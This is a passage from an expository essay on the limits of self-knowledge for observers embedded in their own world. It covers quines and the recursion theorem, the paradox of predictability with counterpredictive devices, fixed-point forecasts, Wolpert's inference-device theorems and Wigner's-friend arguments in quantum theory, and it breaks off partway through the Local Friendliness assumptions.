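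### Short descriptions and programs that print themselves

A description can be much smaller than the thing it describes if that thing has a simple pattern. For example, a short program can generate a world of a million bits that repeats 01 throughout. Few worlds can be compressed this way, because there are fewer than 2^(N−10) descriptions that are more than 10 bits shorter than an N-bit string, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can be shortened by that much. An observer with a compressed description of its world therefore lives in one of the few possible worlds that allow one, and Breuer's theorem doesn't prevent it from specifying those worlds.

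The description must still cover the part of the world that contains it. Computer programs can do this without Royce's regress. A quine is a program that takes no input and prints its own text. The following English instruction works in the same way:

Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the whole instruction again. The quoted text doesn't contain a copy of itself. The person writes it once without quotation marks and once with them, and the two copies together make up the full instruction.

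Kleene's recursion theorem shows that this is possible in any general-purpose programming language. Number all the programs, and let φₙ be the function that program n computes. Take any computable rule f that turns each program number into another. The theorem guarantees that there is some n for which

φₙ = φ_f(n)

so programs n and f(n) compute the same thing. To get a program that prints itself, as Svozil does, let f(y) be the number of a program that ignores its input and prints y. The theorem then supplies an n that does the same as f(n), and f(n) prints n. Program n therefore prints its own number, from which one can recover its text.

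Svozil concludes that a deterministic system capable of universal computation can contain a complete theory of itself. This result is limited because the program prints only its own text, which describes how it starts, and not the full state of the machine at the moment of printing. That state also includes the machine's position in the program and the output it has already written. Svozil adds that the complete theory doesn't make every later event predictable, because no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. There is also no general method for finding a system's rules from its behaviour.

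### Machines that build copies of themselves

In the 1940s John von Neumann used the same idea to design a self-reproducing machine in a two-dimensional cellular automaton. The machine carries a tape that describes its own structure. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, explain that the machine uses the tape twice. It first follows the tape as instructions for building a new machine, then copies the tape into the new machine without interpreting it. Because the machine copies the tape, the tape doesn't have to include a description of itself. Cells use DNA in much the same way, although von Neumann worked out his design before anyone knew DNA's structure.

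Cotler and colleagues show that a world can allow computers without allowing self-reproducing machines. They constructed a one-dimensional automaton in which moving heads can carry out any computation. Each head marks the cells it leaves with an arrow, and a head stops for good if it comes next to another head or reaches a cell that another head has marked. A head can therefore compute a description of itself, but no pattern in this world keeps producing working copies of itself.

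Their paper also raises the question of what counts as containing a description. A pattern of cells, or of electrons in a chip, describes something only under a code, and with a complicated enough code almost any pattern could describe almost anything. Cotler and colleagues require the encoding and decoding to be simpler than the computation attributed to the system. For an embedded observer, the decoder also has to fit inside the world, and a short description is of little use to an observer who lacks the enormous computer needed to unpack it.

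### A universe that simulates itself

*What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2025) applies the recursion theorem to whole universes. The argument relies on the physical Church–Turing thesis, which *Nothing prevents our universe from simulating the universe which is simulating it* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026) explains as the claim that a standard computer program could in principle reproduce any physical process we can observe. If a universe follows a computable law and can contain a general-purpose computer, the recursion theorem allows that computer to run a program that simulates the whole universe, including the computer and the program. Wolpert concludes that we might be living in a simulation that we are running, in which case there would be two identical and equally real instances of us.

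The argument depends heavily on the thesis. Cotler and colleagues point out that it is vague about what counts as simulating a physical system, and it could be false if physics depends on infinitely precise quantities that no program can handle. Wolpert also derives limits on simulation from Rice's theorem. By this theorem, no general method can decide, for every program, a non-trivial question about what that program computes. Whether a program correctly simulates a given universe is such a question.

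A delay removes the apparent conflict between self-simulation and Breuer's theorem. For example, an unbounded cellular automaton might start with a thousand occupied cells on an otherwise blank grid. After a thousand steps its state is still a finite pattern, which a computer inside the automaton can calculate from the starting pattern and the rule. A full printout of that pattern can't fit inside a part of the same pattern, but it can fit inside a part of a later, larger one. By the time the computer finishes printing, the printout therefore describes a past state of the automaton.

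A compressed simulation doesn't need to wait, because the starting pattern and the rule can be short enough to store from the beginning. Together with the number of steps so far, they determine the present state, even if the computer has not yet calculated it. This is possible because the automaton's history is a single sequence of states from one known starting pattern, so the observer has almost no alternative states to tell apart.

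The recursion theorem guarantees that a universe with an accurate simulation of itself can exist, but it gives the inhabitants no way to find out that they live in one. Consider a second universe with the same starting pattern plus one occupied cell, so far from the computer that its effects haven't arrived yet. The computer runs the same program and holds the same record in both universes, but its simulation is accurate only in the first. These are two states of the kind that Breuer's proof begins with, and the inhabitants can't distinguish them until the effects of the extra cell arrive.

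## Predicting a world that contains the prediction

No embedded observer can distinguish every state of a world that contains it. Even if it were given the exact state of the world, all the laws, and unlimited computing power, it could still fail to predict what happens next, because its prediction is an event in the same world and may affect the outcome. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

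### A device that does the opposite

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, distinguish two kinds of predictability. External predictability means that an observer outside the universe could predict everything that happens in it from its laws and its state at one time. Embedded predictability means that some part of the universe could predict everything that happens in it. Rummens and Cuypers assume that determinism implies external predictability and argue that it does not imply embedded predictability. To show this, they need only one event that no embedded predictor can predict correctly, however much it knows and however fast it computes.

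A counterpredictive device is a machine that takes in a prediction of its own output and does the opposite. Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* describes one with two light bulbs, red and blue. At 11:59 the predictor has to press a red or a blue button to show which bulb it expects to light at noon. A simple circuit detects the choice and lights the other bulb at noon.

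Let P be the prediction and A the device's action, with 0 for red and 1 for blue. The predictor succeeds if P = A, but the circuit makes A = 1 − P. Both can hold only if

P = 1 − P

and neither 0 nor 1 satisfies this equation. The only number that does is ½, and there is no button for it.

Knowing more about the circuit doesn't help. Suppose the predictor presses red whenever it can't find a correct answer. It can work out that it will press red and that the blue bulb will light. But if it pressed blue instead, the red bulb would light. *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens, 2022) points out that such a predictor can hold a correct prediction in memory, but revealing the prediction would make it false.

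The device is still fully deterministic, and an outside observer has no trouble predicting it. If U₀ is the state of the universe at the start, the laws give two functions g and h such that

P = g(U₀)

A = h(U₀)

An external observer makes a separate prediction, P*, and needs P* = A. Together with the first two equations, this gives three equations in three unknowns, which always have a solution. In the example, the external observer predicts that the predictor will press red and that the blue bulb will light. The embedded predictor has no separate P*, so it needs P = A. But the first two equations already fix P and A, and the two may not be equal.

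Some early commentators thought the outcome depended on which side could calculate faster, since the predictor might change its answer at the last moment. The deadline of 11:59 prevents this by leaving the circuit a minute to react. Without a deadline, a very fast predictor could wait until the circuit no longer had time to respond, but Rummens and Cuypers reply that this would hardly be a prediction.

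The argument shows that determinism does not guarantee embedded predictability. Rummens and Cuypers also say that embedded predictability is impossible in a deterministic universe, which is too strong, because some deterministic universes may contain no counterpredictive devices. They concede this when they discuss Alvin Goldman's idea of a book that correctly describes the reader's whole life. Someone could read such a book without making it false, but only if the laws and starting conditions happened to fit together in the right way.

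### Popper, MacKay and Scriven

In his 1950 papers, Karl Popper argued that no predictor could predict everything about its own future. One of his reasons was that a machine cannot contain a complete description of itself that includes its own act of describing. He also used Gödel's incompleteness theorem, asking whether a computer could predict if it would later be able to answer a question about the consistency of the information it would then have. Rummens and Cuypers reply that one could build a computer that responds to all such questions with an error message, and that this response would be easy to predict. They set aside Popper's other arguments, which concern limits on information, because their own predictor has all the information it needs.

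Takács defends Popper by arguing that once the device reacts to the predictor, its future depends on what the predictor does, so the predictor has to predict itself. This is true of the light bulbs, but self-prediction alone doesn't make prediction fail. A predictor that always presses red can easily predict that it will. According to Takács, Popper also concluded that the universe as a whole is indeterministic. This doesn't follow, since the circuit and the predictor can both be deterministic.

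Donald MacKay applied the problem to human choices in a series of papers from 1960 onwards. If a scientist predicts your choice from the state of your brain and then tells you the prediction, you change that state by believing it. MacKay held that a choice is "logically indeterminate" until you make it, because a true prediction would have to stay true whether or not you heard and believed it. Rummens and Cuypers object that actions depend on what people hear and believe, so by this standard no statement about a future human action would be true or false.

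They also doubt that unpredictability has much to do with free will. The light-bulb circuit defeats every prediction it receives, but nobody would call it free. And if someone predicts that you will help a neighbour repair a shed, and you have no reason not to, you can still do it freely.

*An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) removed the assumption that the predictor has to reveal its prediction. It describes an agent that wants to prove the predictor wrong, knows what information the predictor has, and can do the same calculations. The agent can therefore work out even a secret prediction and then do something else. This agent does better than one that chooses at random among n options, which would still match the prediction once in every n choices on average.

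Scriven concluded that such behaviour is essentially unpredictable, and that determinism is false if it means that everything is predictable in principle. Rummens and Cuypers think this confuses what the information implies with what someone inside the situation can deduce from it. The information can imply the agent's choice even if the predictor can't work out that choice without changing it.

A third person might also predict the choice. Scriven replied that the agent could try to prove that person wrong too, but admitted that an agent with n options can prove at most n − 1 predictors wrong. With two bulbs, if one predictor says red and another says blue, one of them will be right.

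The agent can't work out an external observer's prediction P* and then do the opposite. P* equals the agent's own action A, so working out P* would require working out A, and doing the opposite would mean that A = not-A.

### Why the predictor fails

Rummens and Cuypers attribute the paradox to the fact that an embedded predictor's predictions are physical events, whereas an external observer's are not. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, replies that this is necessary for the paradox but doesn't explain why a predictor with complete information can't coexist with a counterpredictive device. Nor is it sufficient, since Clairaut's prediction of the return of Halley's comet was also a physical event and had no noticeable effect on the comet. The predictor fails in the light-bulb case because the outcome depends on the prediction in a way that makes every available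 prediction false.

In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019), Ismael argues that no part of the universe could have complete information in the first place. Ismael compares the paradox to John Earman's time travel example, in which a rocket is programmed to fire a probe into its own past unless a safety switch is on. The probe's arrival turns the switch on, so the rocket fires the probe only if it doesn't. In a deterministic world, complete information about the past is also information about the future, so giving it to a counterpredictive device would create a similar loop. In worlds with time travel, restrictions on initial conditions can prevent the contradiction. Ordinary deterministic laws have no such restrictions, so Ismael concludes that the information must be unavailable.

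In Newtonian physics, the missing part is the clause "and nothing else", which a full description of the world must end with and which no collection of facts about particular objects can supply. In special relativity, information is missing because nothing travels faster than light. Suppose the predictor sits next to the light bulbs. Anything that affects its prediction at 11:59 must have been within 9 light-minutes of it at 11:50, but anything within 10 light-minutes at 11:50 can affect the bulbs at noon. A flash of radiation that was 9.5 light-minutes away at 11:50 would arrive at 11:59:30, too late for the prediction but early enough to disturb the circuit. Looking further back doesn't help. At 11:00, the distances are 59 and 60 light-minutes, which still leaves a shell one light-minute thick that the predictor has no information about.

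Relativity gives no objective order in time to events that can't affect each other. Ismael therefore rejects the idea that the events in this shell have already happened and that news of them hasn't arrived yet. On Ismael's view, information about the total state of the world is partly information from the future.

Dorst objects that the predictor doesn't need to know the total state, since it could guess that nothing else will interfere. If the guess is right, the predictor has all the correct information and the paradox returns. In some worlds, the predictor might also be able to know the total state. Dorst imagines a grid world similar to the cellular automaton Conway's Game of Life. If the grid had clearly marked edges, an inhabitant could visit every cell and work out the total state at some past time. The inhabitant could doubt that the edges were real, but could also guess correctly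 that they were.

The missing information also doesn't explain why the predictor fails. Even if the predictor knew that no radiation was coming, P = 1 − P would have no solution. According to the second part of Ismael's account, every way of calculating the device's output from the past goes through the prediction itself, so the prediction interferes with what it predicts. This seems to explain most of the failure, and it applies even to a predictor that knows everything else.

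Dorst's own explanation relies on Humeanism, the view, named after David Hume, that laws summarise everything that ever happens and don't make anything happen. Ismael (2016), in *The Paradox of Predictability*, had earlier connected the paradox with this view, and Dorst defends it against Ismael's later account. Suppose a predictor has the correct total state, calculates without error from what it takes to be the laws, and feeds the result to a counterpredictive device. The device falsifies the prediction, so the predictor must have had the wrong laws. A Humean can explain this, because the failed prediction is one of the events that the laws summarise. Dorst compares it to guessing which melody someone is playing on a piano by playing a note on the same piano, which changes the melody.

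This explanation works only if there is not yet a fact about what the laws are when the predictor makes its prediction. Dorst accepts that it therefore needs a view of time in which future events do not exist yet, either because only the present exists or because only the past and present exist and the world grows as time passes. Both views are hard to reconcile with relativity.

The argument also assumes that the predictor can complete a correct calculation and announce the result. The light bulb example suggests that this assumption fails. The predictor that presses red by default can know the true laws and the true state and still press the wrong button. A predictor that pressed a button only after correctly working out which bulb would light would never press one, and it need not be wrong about the laws either. Dorst describes a researcher, Avi, who guesses the laws and the total state,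 and a jealous colleague, Trey, who plans to calculate what Avi's guess implies and feed the result to a counterpredictive device. Dorst concludes that if Trey succeeds, Avi's guess must be wrong. But Trey's calculation would have to include its own result, so Avi could be right and Trey could fail to complete the calculation.

Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, think the paradox needs no special explanation. Their example is "I correctly predict that you will have eggs for breakfast tomorrow", followed by the claim that hearing this will make you choose something else. The two claims simply contradict each other, without involving determinism or perfect knowledge. The same problem would arise for a being that received messages from the future without calculating anything.

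Dorst agrees that the situation is logically impossible, but thinks an explanation is still worth having. Mathematicians often look for a proof that explains why a theorem is true even when they have already proved it. Similarly, an unstoppable force can't meet an immovable object, but it is more informative to learn that no force is too large to stop. Garrett and Joaquin seem right that the paradox doesn't require a new theory of laws or of time. But a forecaster who knows only that the situation is contradictory still can't tell which predictions will come true after being announced.

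### When a prediction can allow for its own effect

If an outcome depends on a prediction P through some response f, then A = f(P), and the prediction is correct if

P = f(P)

A value that satisfies this equation is called a fixed point of f. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani used fixed points to show that a public economic forecast can be correct even if people react to it. Herbert Simon did the same for election forecasts that year.

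Suppose a published forecast that a candidate will win a share p of the vote leads to an actual share of 0.7 − 0.4p. The candidate's supporters might stay at home when victory looks certain, for example. A forecast of 70 percent then produces a result of 42 percent, and a forecast of 42 percent produces 53.2 percent. Both are wrong, but a correct forecast exists:

p = 0.7 − 0.4p

1.4p = 0.7

p = 0.5

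If the pollster publishes 50 percent, the candidate gets 50 percent. The pollster can find this number without solving the equation by calculating the result a forecast would produce, using that result as the next forecast, and repeating. Starting from 70 percent, the results are 42, 53.2, 48.7 and 50.5 percent, each 0.4 times as far from 50 as the last. This method can fail. If the result were 1 − p, a forecast of 70 percent would lead to 30 percent, which would lead back to 70, so the pollster would never reach the fixed point, which would still be 50 percent.

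Any continuous response of this kind has a fixed point. The difference between the result and the forecast, f(p) − p, can't be negative at p = 0, because no candidate gets less than zero votes, or positive at p = 1, because no candidate gets more than all of them. Because the response has no jumps, the difference must be zero for some p from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to forecasts of several quantities at once.

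The proof doesn't show how voters will respond, and a pollster who gets the response wrong will publish the wrong number. The proof also fails if the response has a jump. Suppose the candidate gets 40 percent after any forecast above 50 percent, and 60 percent after any other forecast. The only possible results are 40 and 60 percent, but a forecast of 40 leads to 60 and a forecast of 60 leads to 40, so no forecast is correct.

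A response can also have several fixed points. If depositors believe a forecast that their bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and cause it to fail, but if they believe a forecast that it will survive, they may leave their money there, and it survives. Either forecast would be correct if published, so the forecaster can't choose between them on accuracy alone. Ismael thinks decisions are similar. A person who answers "What will I decide?" by deciding can't get the answer wrong, and is therefore free to choose the answer with the best consequences. The person can still be wrong about what they will do, since people don't always act on their decisions.

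### Yes-or-no predictions and chance

A yes-or-no prediction allows only two forecasts, so there is no intermediate forecast that could match the result. There are four ways to respond.

| Response to the forecast | Result after "no" | Result after "yes" | Correct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always no | no | no | no |
| Always yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Do what it says | no | yes | either |
| Do the opposite | yes | no | none |

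Only the counterpredictive response has no fixed point, so the table doesn't support Rummens and Cuypers's description of solvable cases as exceptional. With n possible outcomes, the proportion of response rules that have no fixed point is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is 25 percent for two outcomes, about 30 percent for three, and never more than 37 percent. These figures don't measure how common each rule is in the world. Ordinary predictions about planets and tides mostly belong in the first two rows, because making them hardly affects the outcome.

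A predictor can look for a correct forecast by testing the possible ones. *Oracle predictions don't apply to non-existent worlds* describes a predictor that simulates announcing each candidate prediction and checks whether it would then come true. In the light bulb example, it would test red and blue and find that neither prediction would come true.

Announcing a probability instead of a definite outcome can make a correct prediction possible. Suppose the predictor announces a probability p that the blue bulb will light, and the device then lights it with probability 1 − p. An announcement of 50 percent is then correct. Scriven argued that an agent can defeat statistical predictions too. If the predictor says the agent will choose from a certain half of its options r percent of the time, the agent can choose from that half 100 − r percent of the time. But this fails when r is 50, because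 the two percentages are then the same.

A device can still make every such announcement wrong if its response changes abruptly. For example, it could light blue when the announced probability of blue is 50 percent or less, and red otherwise. After an announcement of 50 percent, it would light blue every time. Reflective oracles, discussed later with other formal models of agents, handle such jumps by randomising some of their answers.

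Whether randomness helps the predictor depends on who randomises and when. If the predictor tosses a coin to decide which button to press, and the circuit then reads the button, the prediction is still wrong every time. If the device has to choose a bulb without knowing how the coin landed, or ignores the prediction and chooses at random, the predictor is right half the time on average. Randomness can therefore save the predictor from certain failure, but it can't make the predictions reliable.

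### Wolpert's inference devices

The paradox of predictability needs a machine that reacts to predictions. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved a related limit that needs no such machine and applies to observation, memory and control as well as prediction. It starts with a set of possible worlds, each of which is a complete history of the universe that its laws allow. An inference device consists of two functions on these worlds:

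- The setup function, X, gives how the device is set up in each world, including the question it is supposed to answer.
- The conclusion function, Y, gives the device's answer in each world, which is always yes or no.

The device weakly infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity can have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to whether the quantity has that value. "Guarantees" means that the answer is correct in every world where the device has that setup. In the following example with four worlds, the device predicts the weather.

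| World | Setup X | Answer Y | Sky at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Will it be cloudy?" | yes | cloudy |
| 2 | "Will it be cloudy?" | no | clear |
| 3 | "Will it be clear?" | yes | clear |
| 4 | "Will it be clear?" | no | cloudy |

Every answer is correct, so the device weakly infers the state of the sky. Now suppose the device has to infer its own answer. It needs a setup that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is your answer no?" In worlds 1 and 3 it answers yes, which is wrong because it didn't answer no. In worlds 2 and 4 it answers no, which is wrong because it did. The device is wrong in all four worlds, so no setup works.

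The same reasoning applies to any device in any set of worlds. The device can only answer yes or no, and both answers are wrong, so every device fails on at least one yes-or-no question. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, calls this the first Laplace's demon theorem.

The theorem makes no assumptions about the laws of physics. It holds in a finite world without chaos or quantum mechanics, and for devices with unlimited computing power or faster-than-light signals. Even a computer that correctly simulates its whole universe, including itself, can't answer the question correctly. More time doesn't help either, because the proof doesn't depend on when the device answers. Its conclusion would be wrong even if it answered after the event or had the correct answer stored in its program from the start. Adding a second device for the questions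 that defeat the first, and a supervisor to choose between them, doesn't get around the theorem, because the two devices and the supervisor together form another inference device, which fails on a question about its own answer.

Weak inference is a very generous standard. A device meets it even if it gives the right answer by accident, or if its setup was meant for a different question. This makes the theorem stronger, because devices fail even by this standard. It also means that meeting the standard doesn't show that a device understands or knows anything.

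### Two devices that predict each other

Another device can often answer the question that the first one can't. For example, a colleague who reads the first device's screen can say whether its answer is no. But by the second demon theorem, two devices can't both weakly infer each other's answers if their setups are independent, meaning that every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other in at least one world. Wolpert calls such devices distinguishable.

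Suppose Alice and Bob could. Alice would then have a setup that correctly answers "Is Bob's answer yes?", so her answer must match Bob's. Bob would have a setup that correctly answers "Is Alice's answer no?", so his answer must be the opposite of hers. Because Alice and Bob are distinguishable, both setups occur together in some world. In that world, their answers would have to be both the same and different, which is impossible.

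The condition is essential, as another set of four worlds shows.

| World | Alice asks about Bob's answer | Bob asks about Alice's answer | Alice's answer | Bob's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Is it yes?" | "Is it yes?" | yes | yes |
| 2 | "Is it yes?" | "Is it yes?" | no | no |
| 3 | "Is it no?" | "Is it no?" | yes | no |
| 4 | "Is it no?" | "Is it no?" | no | yes |

Alice and Bob are right about each other in every world. This is possible because they always ask the same question, so Alice's "Is it yes?" never occurs with Bob's "Is it no?". They are not distinguishable, because the setup of one fixes the setup of the other. If they could choose their questions independently, some worlds would have the missing combinations, and in those worlds at least one of them would be wrong.

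The theorem allows inference in one direction. Wolpert gives an example with a grid of purple and yellow particles, where the row determines the purple device's setup and the column determines the yellow device's. If the spins match all along one row and are opposite all along another, the purple device can infer the yellow one. The yellow device then can't infer the purple one, whatever the rest of the grid looks like. In any group of mutually distinguishable devices, at most one can infer all the others.

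### How much these limits matter

Wolpert shows that the first theorem's question, "Is your answer no?", can take a form that seems to be about something else. In a deterministic universe, the laws fix what each state in which the device's display shows yes at 11 o'clock will become by noon. Before 11, the device is asked whether the universe at noon will be outside the set of these resulting states. The correct answer is yes exactly when the device's answer at 11 is no. This form of the question addresses the objection that the theorem relies on a trick, since a weather forecaster who can't correctly answer "Is your answer no?" hasn't failed at forecasting the weather.

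This doesn't fully meet the objection, because the question is still about the device's answer in another form, and few people would want to ask it. Counterpredictive devices meet the objection better. Suppose the question is "Will the blue bulb light?", and the circuit lights the blue bulb exactly when the device answers no. The question is now about an ordinary object, but the device still can't answer it correctly, for the same reason as before. The second theorem also applies to more than trick questions, since people often want to know what other people or machines will conclude.

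Neither theorem shows how often such cases arise. Wolpert remarks that the limits often don't matter in practice, because people usually want to know about particular quantities rather than every possible one. For any given quantity, some inference device can infer it. But this is a mathematical statement about functions on possible worlds, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone could build the device.

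Ismael gives examples of predictions that do and don't affect what they predict. Someone who predicts how lower temperatures will affect the tides in New Zealand can ignore the effects of the prediction, but publishing an election forecast may change who turns out to vote, and investors act on one another's predictions all the time. A correct model of how people would behave without a forecast isn't enough for these forecasters. They also need to know how people will respond to the forecast, and whether any forecast would still come true after people respond to it.

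## Observers inside quantum systems

In every model so far, an observer's record has had one definite value, even if no one else could find it out. When quantum theory describes the observer as well as the object, the record may not have one definite value.

A vertical measurement of an atom's spin always gives either up (↑) or down (↓). The atom can also be in a superposition, α|↑⟩ + β|↓⟩, and by the Born rule the measurement then gives up with probability |α|² and down with probability |β|². A superposition differs from an unknown value because an atom in the state (|↑⟩ + |↓⟩)/√2 always gives "right" in a horizontal measurement, while an atom that is already up or down, but we don't know which, gives right only half the time. Two systems are entangled if their joint state cannot be written as a separate state for each. For example, vertical measurements of two atoms in the entangled state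 (|↑↑⟩ + |↓↓⟩)/√2 always agree.

### Wigner's friend

In 1961 Eugene Wigner imagined a friend in a sealed laboratory who measures the vertical spin of an atom in the state (|↑⟩ + |↓⟩)/√2. The friend sees one result, and then assigns the atom one of two states:

|↑⟩ or |↓⟩

Wigner is outside and treats the atom and the friend together as one closed quantum system. The measurement takes the friend from a ready state to "saw up" if the spin is up, and to "saw down" if it is down. Because quantum evolution is linear, a superposition of spins leads to a superposition of friends:

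Ψ = (|saw up⟩|↑⟩ + |saw down⟩|↓⟩)/√2

This is the entangled state that the quantum version of the XOR measurement produces, except that the record is a person. In *Testing the reality of Wigner's friend's observations*, Bong, Utreras-Alarcón and colleagues (2019) trace the conflict to two textbook rules. An isolated system changes smoothly and reversibly, but a measured system jumps at random to a state that matches the result, a jump physicists call collapse. Both rules seem to apply to the friend.

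David Deutsch later pointed out that Wigner could in principle check the state Ψ by measuring the whole laboratory. This test always succeeds if Wigner's description is right, but only half the time if the friend's measurement has collapsed the state to one of the two alternatives. The friend can even send out a note that reads "I have seen a definite result" without affecting the test, as long as the note doesn't reveal which result.

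Frauchiger and Renner (2018), in *Quantum theory cannot consistently describe the use of itself*, see no contradiction in Wigner's original story, because Wigner and his friend assign different states to the atom only because the friend knows the result and Wigner doesn't. This difference in knowledge doesn't reconcile the collapse rule with Deutsch's test, but the friend could have a definite result that the quantum state leaves out. According to Jones and Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, Lostaglio and Bowles showed that the original thought experiment has a classical explanation of this kind. Theorists needed more than one laboratory or more than one particle to challenge the idea of a definite result.

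### Von Neumann's movable cut

The movable boundary between observer and observed, which Fields uses as a test, comes from John von Neumann's 1932 book on the foundations of quantum mechanics. Physicists now call it the cut, and the quantum state describes only what lies on the observed side. The predicted probability of "up" is 1/2 for each of three positions of the cut. If the cut comes directly after the atom, the Born rule gives this probability for spin up. If it comes after the measuring device, the atom and device are entangled, and 1/2 is the probability that the display shows "up". If it comes after the friend, 1/2 is the probability that Wigner hears "up" when he asks for the result.

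The position of the cut matters in Deutsch's test, because the test for Ψ succeeds half the time if the cut is inside the laboratory and always if it is outside. The cut can therefore be moved freely only if nobody can perform such a test on everything the cut might include. In practice nobody can do this to a person, because light and air quickly carry traces of the result out of the room. Wigner concluded that collapse must happen by the time the chain reaches an observer, which would fix the cut there and make observers an exception to ordinary quantum laws.

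### What a quantum observer can know about itself

In 1983 and 1987, David Albert described an automaton that measures itself. Yurov restates the construction in formulas in *The Gödelizing Quantum-Mechanical Automata*. In a simple case, the automaton has two blank memories and measures the vertical spin of an atom in the state (|↑⟩ + |↓⟩)/√2. It records the result in its first memory, which leaves the atom and this memory in a joint state Ψ. The automaton then tests whether they are in Ψ. The answer is certain to be yes, so the test disturbs nothing, and the automaton writes "yes" in its second memory.

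Both memories now give correct predictions. A measurement of the vertical spin will give the result in the first memory, and a test for Ψ instead will give yes. But these two quantities are incompatible, and an external automaton could not predict both. If it recorded the spin, its memory would become entangled with the atom and the first automaton, and a test for Ψ would then succeed only half the time. Albert concluded that an automaton can predict some combinations of facts only about itself. Being part of the system is an advantage here, whereas in Breuer's theorem it only limits what an observer can know.

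Monton (1998), in *Quantum-Mechanical Self-Measurement*, replies that the automaton can predict and measure both quantities but can't know both values at the same time. One reason to accept this distinction is that, on the standard reading of quantum theory, neither the spin nor the first memory has a definite value in the state Ψ. The memory is correct only in the sense that it would match the spin if someone measured both, and measuring them would destroy Ψ. This reason doesn't apply in interpretations where the memory has a definite value all along.

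Breuer applied the limit on self-measurement to quantum theory and reached a conclusion called subjective decoherence. Decoherence is the process that makes a superposition behave like a random mixture. Ψ can be compared with a mixture in which the friend and atom are in either |saw up⟩|↑⟩ or |saw down⟩|↓⟩, each with probability 1/2. As *Relational Quantum Measurements, Information and State Collapse* explains, Breuer obtains the inside observer's state by a partial trace, which averages over everything except the observer. Both Ψ and the mixture then give "saw up" and "saw down" with probability 1/2 each. The friend can't tell them apart by examining its own record and may take Ψ for the mixture every time, but Wigner can distinguish them with Deutsch's test.

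Albert's automaton is consistent with this limit. Its second memory can detect Ψ only because it is not part of the pair being tested (the atom and the first memory), so it observes the first memory from outside, as Wigner observes his friend. The same limit applies to the atom and both memories together.

*Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* objects that single runs do differ from the inside, because the observer is definitely in one of the two states in the mixture but in neither in Ψ. It would be strange if every run differed but a long series of runs showed no difference. But the observer would have to register the difference, and in standard quantum theory no measurement of its record alone can reveal it.

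### Agents who reason about one another

Frauchiger and Renner extended Wigner's thought experiment to four agents, here called Fay, Finn, Wanda and Will, who all use quantum theory. Fay and Finn are in separate sealed laboratories, and Wanda and Will are outside.

1. Fay tosses a quantum coin that lands heads with probability 1/3 and tails with probability 2/3. After heads, Fay sends Finn an atom with spin down. After tails, the atom is in the state (|↓⟩ + |↑⟩)/√2.
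2. Finn measures the atom's vertical spin.
3. Wanda tests whether Fay's laboratory is in the state (|heads⟩ − |tails⟩)/√2, and announces "ok" if it is and "fail" if not.
4. Will tests whether Finn's laboratory is in the state (|down⟩ − |up⟩)/√2, and announces the result in the same way.

From outside, the two laboratories are in this state after the second step:

(|heads, down⟩ + |tails, down⟩ + |tails, up⟩)/√3

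Suppose Wanda gets ok. In the part of the state where Finn saw down, Fay's laboratory is in the state (|heads⟩ + |tails⟩)/√2, for which Wanda's measurement never gives ok, so Finn must have seen up. Finn can then infer that the coin landed tails, because after heads the spin would have been down. Fay, after seeing tails, knows that Finn's laboratory will be in the state (|down⟩ + |up⟩)/√2, for which Will's measurement never gives ok. By this reasoning, Will is certain to get fail.

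Quantum theory gives a different answer for the two laboratories as a whole. The amplitude for both tests to give ok is ½(1 − 1 + 1)/√3, and the probability is its square:

P(ok, ok) = 1/12

Wanda gets ok in one round out of six, and in half of those rounds Will gets ok too. If they keep repeating the experiment, Will eventually gets the result that the reasoning ruled out.

The argument uses three assumptions:

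- Q: if the Born rule gives a result probability 1, an agent can be certain of it, even when the measured system contains other agents.
- C: if an agent is certain that another agent, using the same theory, is certain of a result, the first agent can be certain of it too.
- S: an agent who is certain that a measurement has one result must deny that it has a different one.

No theory can satisfy all three assumptions. *Wigner and his many friends* (2019) describes how Frauchiger and Renner moderated their conclusion. In 2016 they concluded that no single-world interpretation can be logically consistent, but in 2018 they concluded only that quantum theory can't be straightforwardly extended to complex systems.

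Even the weaker conclusion depends on what Q includes. Lazarovici and Hubert (2019), in *How Quantum Mechanics can consistently describe the use of itself*, point to a partly hidden assumption that measurements inside a laboratory do not collapse its state for those outside. But Fay gives the atom a state of its own after seeing tails, as if the coin toss had collapsed the state. Lazarovici and Hubert find no inconsistency once the description covers the whole physical situation. Fay's forecast doesn't account for the effect of Wanda's measurement on the laboratory that contains Fay's record. Without that measurement, "tails" and Will's "ok" would never occur together.

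In *It's hard to think when someone Hadamards your brain*, Aaronson presents the argument as Hardy's paradox, a known puzzle about two quantum bits, with observers in place of the bits. A Hadamard operation turns a definite bit into a superposition. *A Consistent Approach to Modeling Quantum Observers* likewise treats the friends' observations as entanglement and gives each friend a "knowledge" bit, which flips when the friend comes to believe a statement. Wanda's test can therefore disturb Fay's beliefs as well as Fay's record of the coin.

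Frauchiger and Renner arranged the timing so that no agent refers to a record that no longer exists. This answers the simplest form of the objection, but Fay's certainty about Will must still hold after Wanda's test. The theorem therefore seems to show that agents can't freely combine one another's conclusions when someone may perform such tests on those agents. Agents in Spekkens' toy theory don't face this problem.

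### Local Friendliness

The second theorem doesn't require agents to reason about each other. It developed from Brukner's *A No-Go Theorem for Observer-Independent Facts* (2018), which combined Wigner's friend with the kind of experiment used to test Bell's theorem. Bong and colleagues point out that Brukner's assumption of observer-independent facts gives values even to measurements that nobody performed. A critic can therefore reject it without doubting anything that the friends actually saw. Their own theorem refers only to observed results, and rests on three assumptions that they jointly call Local Friendliness:

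- Absoluteness of Observed Events: an observed event is a real, single event, and not relative to anything or anyone.
- No-Superdeterminism: freely chosen settings are uncorrelated with earlier relevant events.
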